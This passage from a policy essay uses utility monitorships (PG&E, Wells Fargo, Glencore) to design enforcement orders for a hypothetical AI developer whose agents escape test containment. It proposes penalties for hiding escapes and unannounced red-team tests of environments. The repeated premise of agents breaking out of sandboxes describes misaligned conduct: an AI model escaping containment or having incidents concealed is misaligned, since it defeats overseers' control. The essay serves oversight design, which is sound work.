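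According to the monitor's list of victims, 106 people died in the fires of 2017 and 2018, before the court added any wildfire conditions, and five died in later fires. (Alsup's total of 113 seems to include two people killed in 2015, before probation began.) The drop doesn't prove that the new conditions worked, because one fire accounts for 84 of the deaths and a change in the wind can decide whether a fire reaches a town. The Dixie Fire alone burned more than 960,000 acres, well over half of the five-year total.

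Alsup answered the climate argument well when he said that worse conditions were a reason to take more care. The speed of some late reforms supports him. Within weeks of the Dixie Fire's start, PG&E changed the settings on its equipment in dangerous areas so that a damaged line would lose power faster. By its own count, this cut the fires its equipment started there by 46 percent from the average of the previous three years. PG&E could probably have made the change before the fire, since it took only a few weeks.

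The hazard therefore helps explain why the fires were so destructive, but not why PG&E took known precautions so late. The order's weakness was that it relied on targets from the company's plan, which mostly measured miles of work rather than how much the work reduced the danger. An AI developer given a yearly quota of containment checks could similarly meet it by checking only its safest test environments.

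### How orders end

PG&E's probation expired in January 2022, although Judge Alsup considered the company a "continuing menace to California". The closest precedent seemed to rule out probation longer than five years, and Alsup would not extend the term without a request from prosecutors. ABC10 reported that he had invited them in open court to file one, but they did not.

A fixed term lets the company plan ahead and prevents the monitor from prolonging a profitable job. But the order expires whether or not anything has changed, so managers who dislike it can wait for it to end.

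Some orders end with a certificate, as Volkswagen's monitorship did, so their end depends on someone's judgment of the company. Others last until the company meets a condition. The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's growth for more than seven years and removed the cap in June 2025, only after the bank had completed the required reforms and outside reviews. It initially left the rest of the order in force. Relaxing supervision in stages like this is called step-down. Some Justice Department agreements also do it by having a monitor stay for two years and the company report on itself for a third year.

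An authority can also end an order early. In March 2025 the Justice Department ended two monitorships more than a year early at Glencore, a mining and commodities company that had pleaded guilty to bribery and market manipulation. The department's Criminal Division ended others after a review that spring. Under its new policy, prosecutors were to consider how far a company had reduced its risks, how mature its compliance program was and whether it had reported its own misconduct.

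Those criteria are sensible, and a company that can earn an early release has a reason to reform quickly. Gallo and colleagues estimate that a monitor costs tens of millions of dollars, which is hard to justify at a company that has already changed. But monitors' reports are rarely public, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies released in 2025 had improved or had benefited from a change of policy. If managers elsewhere suspect it was the change of policy, they will put their effort into lobbying.

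Supervision can continue in another form after probation ends. When PG&E's ended, the California Public Utilities Commission set up an Independent Safety Monitor to support its own oversight of the company. A second monitor, working under a court judgment that followed a 2019 fire in Sonoma County, re-examines a sample of PG&E's inspections and records a "deficiency" when the company misses a commitment (Sonoma County District Attorney, *Second Annual Compliance Report*, 2024). In its first year it found 14 deficiencies in PG&E's inspections of distribution equipment and none in those of transmission equipment (Sonoma County District Attorney, *Annual Compliance Report*, 2023). The state was less demanding about safety certification. PG&E still received a safety certificate because it had met the legal requirements (Dalton, *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded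 Safety Certificate*, 2022).

### Paying only for demonstrated results

Jennings thinks the trouble begins when the authority and the company sign. The authority reduces the company's penalty in return for reforms before anyone knows whether they will work. If the reforms fail, the company still keeps the full reduction unless the authority later revokes it, which it seldom does.

He proposes "follow-up enforcement", in which the company gets credit only for results it has demonstrated. First the authority and the company set an objective. The company then finds the causes of the misconduct, tests a remedy and a way of measuring its effect, and adjusts both as it learns. At the end, the authority assesses the results and decides how much credit the company has earned.

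Suppose Developer A faces a $100 million penalty, and the regulator offers to take off $40 million for reforms that would cost the company $30 million. If the regulator grants the discount immediately and would revoke it for only one in five companies that fail to reform, Developer A's expected loss from doing nothing is $8 million, which is less than the reforms would cost. If Developer A instead pays the full $100 million and gets $40 million back only after the reforms have worked, doing nothing costs it the whole $40 million.

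This depends on measuring results well. Developer A's six escapes a year are too few to show a moderate improvement, so it could win or lose the refund by chance. It would also have a $40 million incentive to hide escapes. And if its engineers try hard but can't yet contain the agents, the company gets nothing back. Jennings expects the problems with the present approach to be worst when the authority is a generalist, such as a prosecutor, but a generalist is also the most likely to need help measuring the results.

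### Reviews, lawsuits and lasting effects

Violations seem to return after monitors leave, but some other interventions have had longer-lasting effects. Alexandra Kalev and Frank Dobbin compared two ways of enforcing American civil rights law against employers. In a compliance review, federal officials examine how a government contractor hires and promotes people, and can make it change its procedures. In a lawsuit, somebody claims that the employer discriminated and usually seeks money. Kalev and Dobbin found that compliance reviews increased the share of women and Black people in management more than lawsuits did, and that the effects of the reviews lasted longer.

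They attribute this to what each method changes. A review changes an employer's routines, such as how it advertises jobs, and people tend to keep following those routines after the officials leave. A lawsuit mainly makes discrimination more expensive, and managers may forget the expense. The study measured who held management jobs, so new paperwork alone couldn't have produced the result.

Officials and plaintiffs did not choose employers at random, so their choices may explain some of the difference. The finding is still a reason to prefer an order that changes how a company makes decisions over one that only punishes it. An AI developer would also need to update the routines with each new model.

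### Breach and exit clauses for Developer A

The containment duty already stops a type of test after an escape. For other breaches, the regulator could add this:

The regulator may give Developer A 10 days to correct a missed duty. After that, Developer A pays $250,000 a day until it complies. If it misses a second deadline within a year, the order lasts six months longer, and the monitor may inspect any system that Developer A uses to train or test agents. If Developer A hides an escape, it pays $100 million, and the regulator may remove any executive who knew about it from decisions about testing. Developer A may appeal to a court, but any suspension of tests continues during the appeal.

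The penalty for hiding an escape is large because reporting one is costly. Suppose each suspension costs Developer A $10 million, and a developer caught hiding an escape faces both the suspension and the penalty. If Developer A expects to get caught half the time, any penalty above $10 million makes reporting cheaper on average. If it expects to get caught only one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed $90 million. Better detection would let the regulator use a smaller penalty, which a court would be more likely to uphold.

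The regulator should ask a court to adopt the order as a decree. The court could then hold a company in contempt for refusing to pay or to stop testing. New officials would also find a decree harder to drop, although a judge may be reluctant to refuse when both sides want to end it.

For the ending, the order could provide:

After two years, Developer A may apply to leave the order. A firm that is neither the monitor nor a supplier of Developer A then attacks 50 randomly chosen test environments without notice, and retries every escape route Developer A has closed. If no attack succeeds, the monitor halves its visits. If none succeeds in the next round, at least six months later, the order ends. If Developer A hasn't passed two rounds in a row within five years, the monitor leaves, but Developer A may not test agents on hacking tasks until it does. For three years after the monitor leaves,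 Developer A keeps its test logs, and the regulator may repeat the attacks without notice at Developer A's expense. If an attack succeeds, the monitor returns for a year.

Two rounds are much harder to pass by luck than one. If 5 percent of Developer A's environments have a weakness that the firm would find, the company has about an 8 percent chance of passing a single round. If it could attempt a single round six times, it would have an almost 40 percent chance of passing at least once. Its chance of passing two particular rounds in a row is less than 1 percent. The test is also hard on good companies, since one with weaknesses in just 1 percent of its environments would pass two rounds in a row only about 37 percent of the time. Developer A would probably ask the regulator to tolerate minor weaknesses. The regulator could agree to ignore any that wouldn't have let an agent reach the internet.

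The five-year limit deals with the problem Alsup faced. PG&E had to keep supplying electricity whether or not it had reformed, so the end of its probation left the public exposed to the same danger. Developer A, by contrast, can keep serving its customers without running hacking tests, so even if it never learns to contain its agents, the monitorship can end on a known date without the most dangerous work starting again.

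Checks after the monitor leaves are also fairly cheap. If each round costs $1 million and the regulator orders two a year, three years of checks would cost $6 million, compared with $10 million for one year of the monitor. Developer A wouldn't know when the next round was coming, so it would always have to keep its environments secure to be confident of passing.
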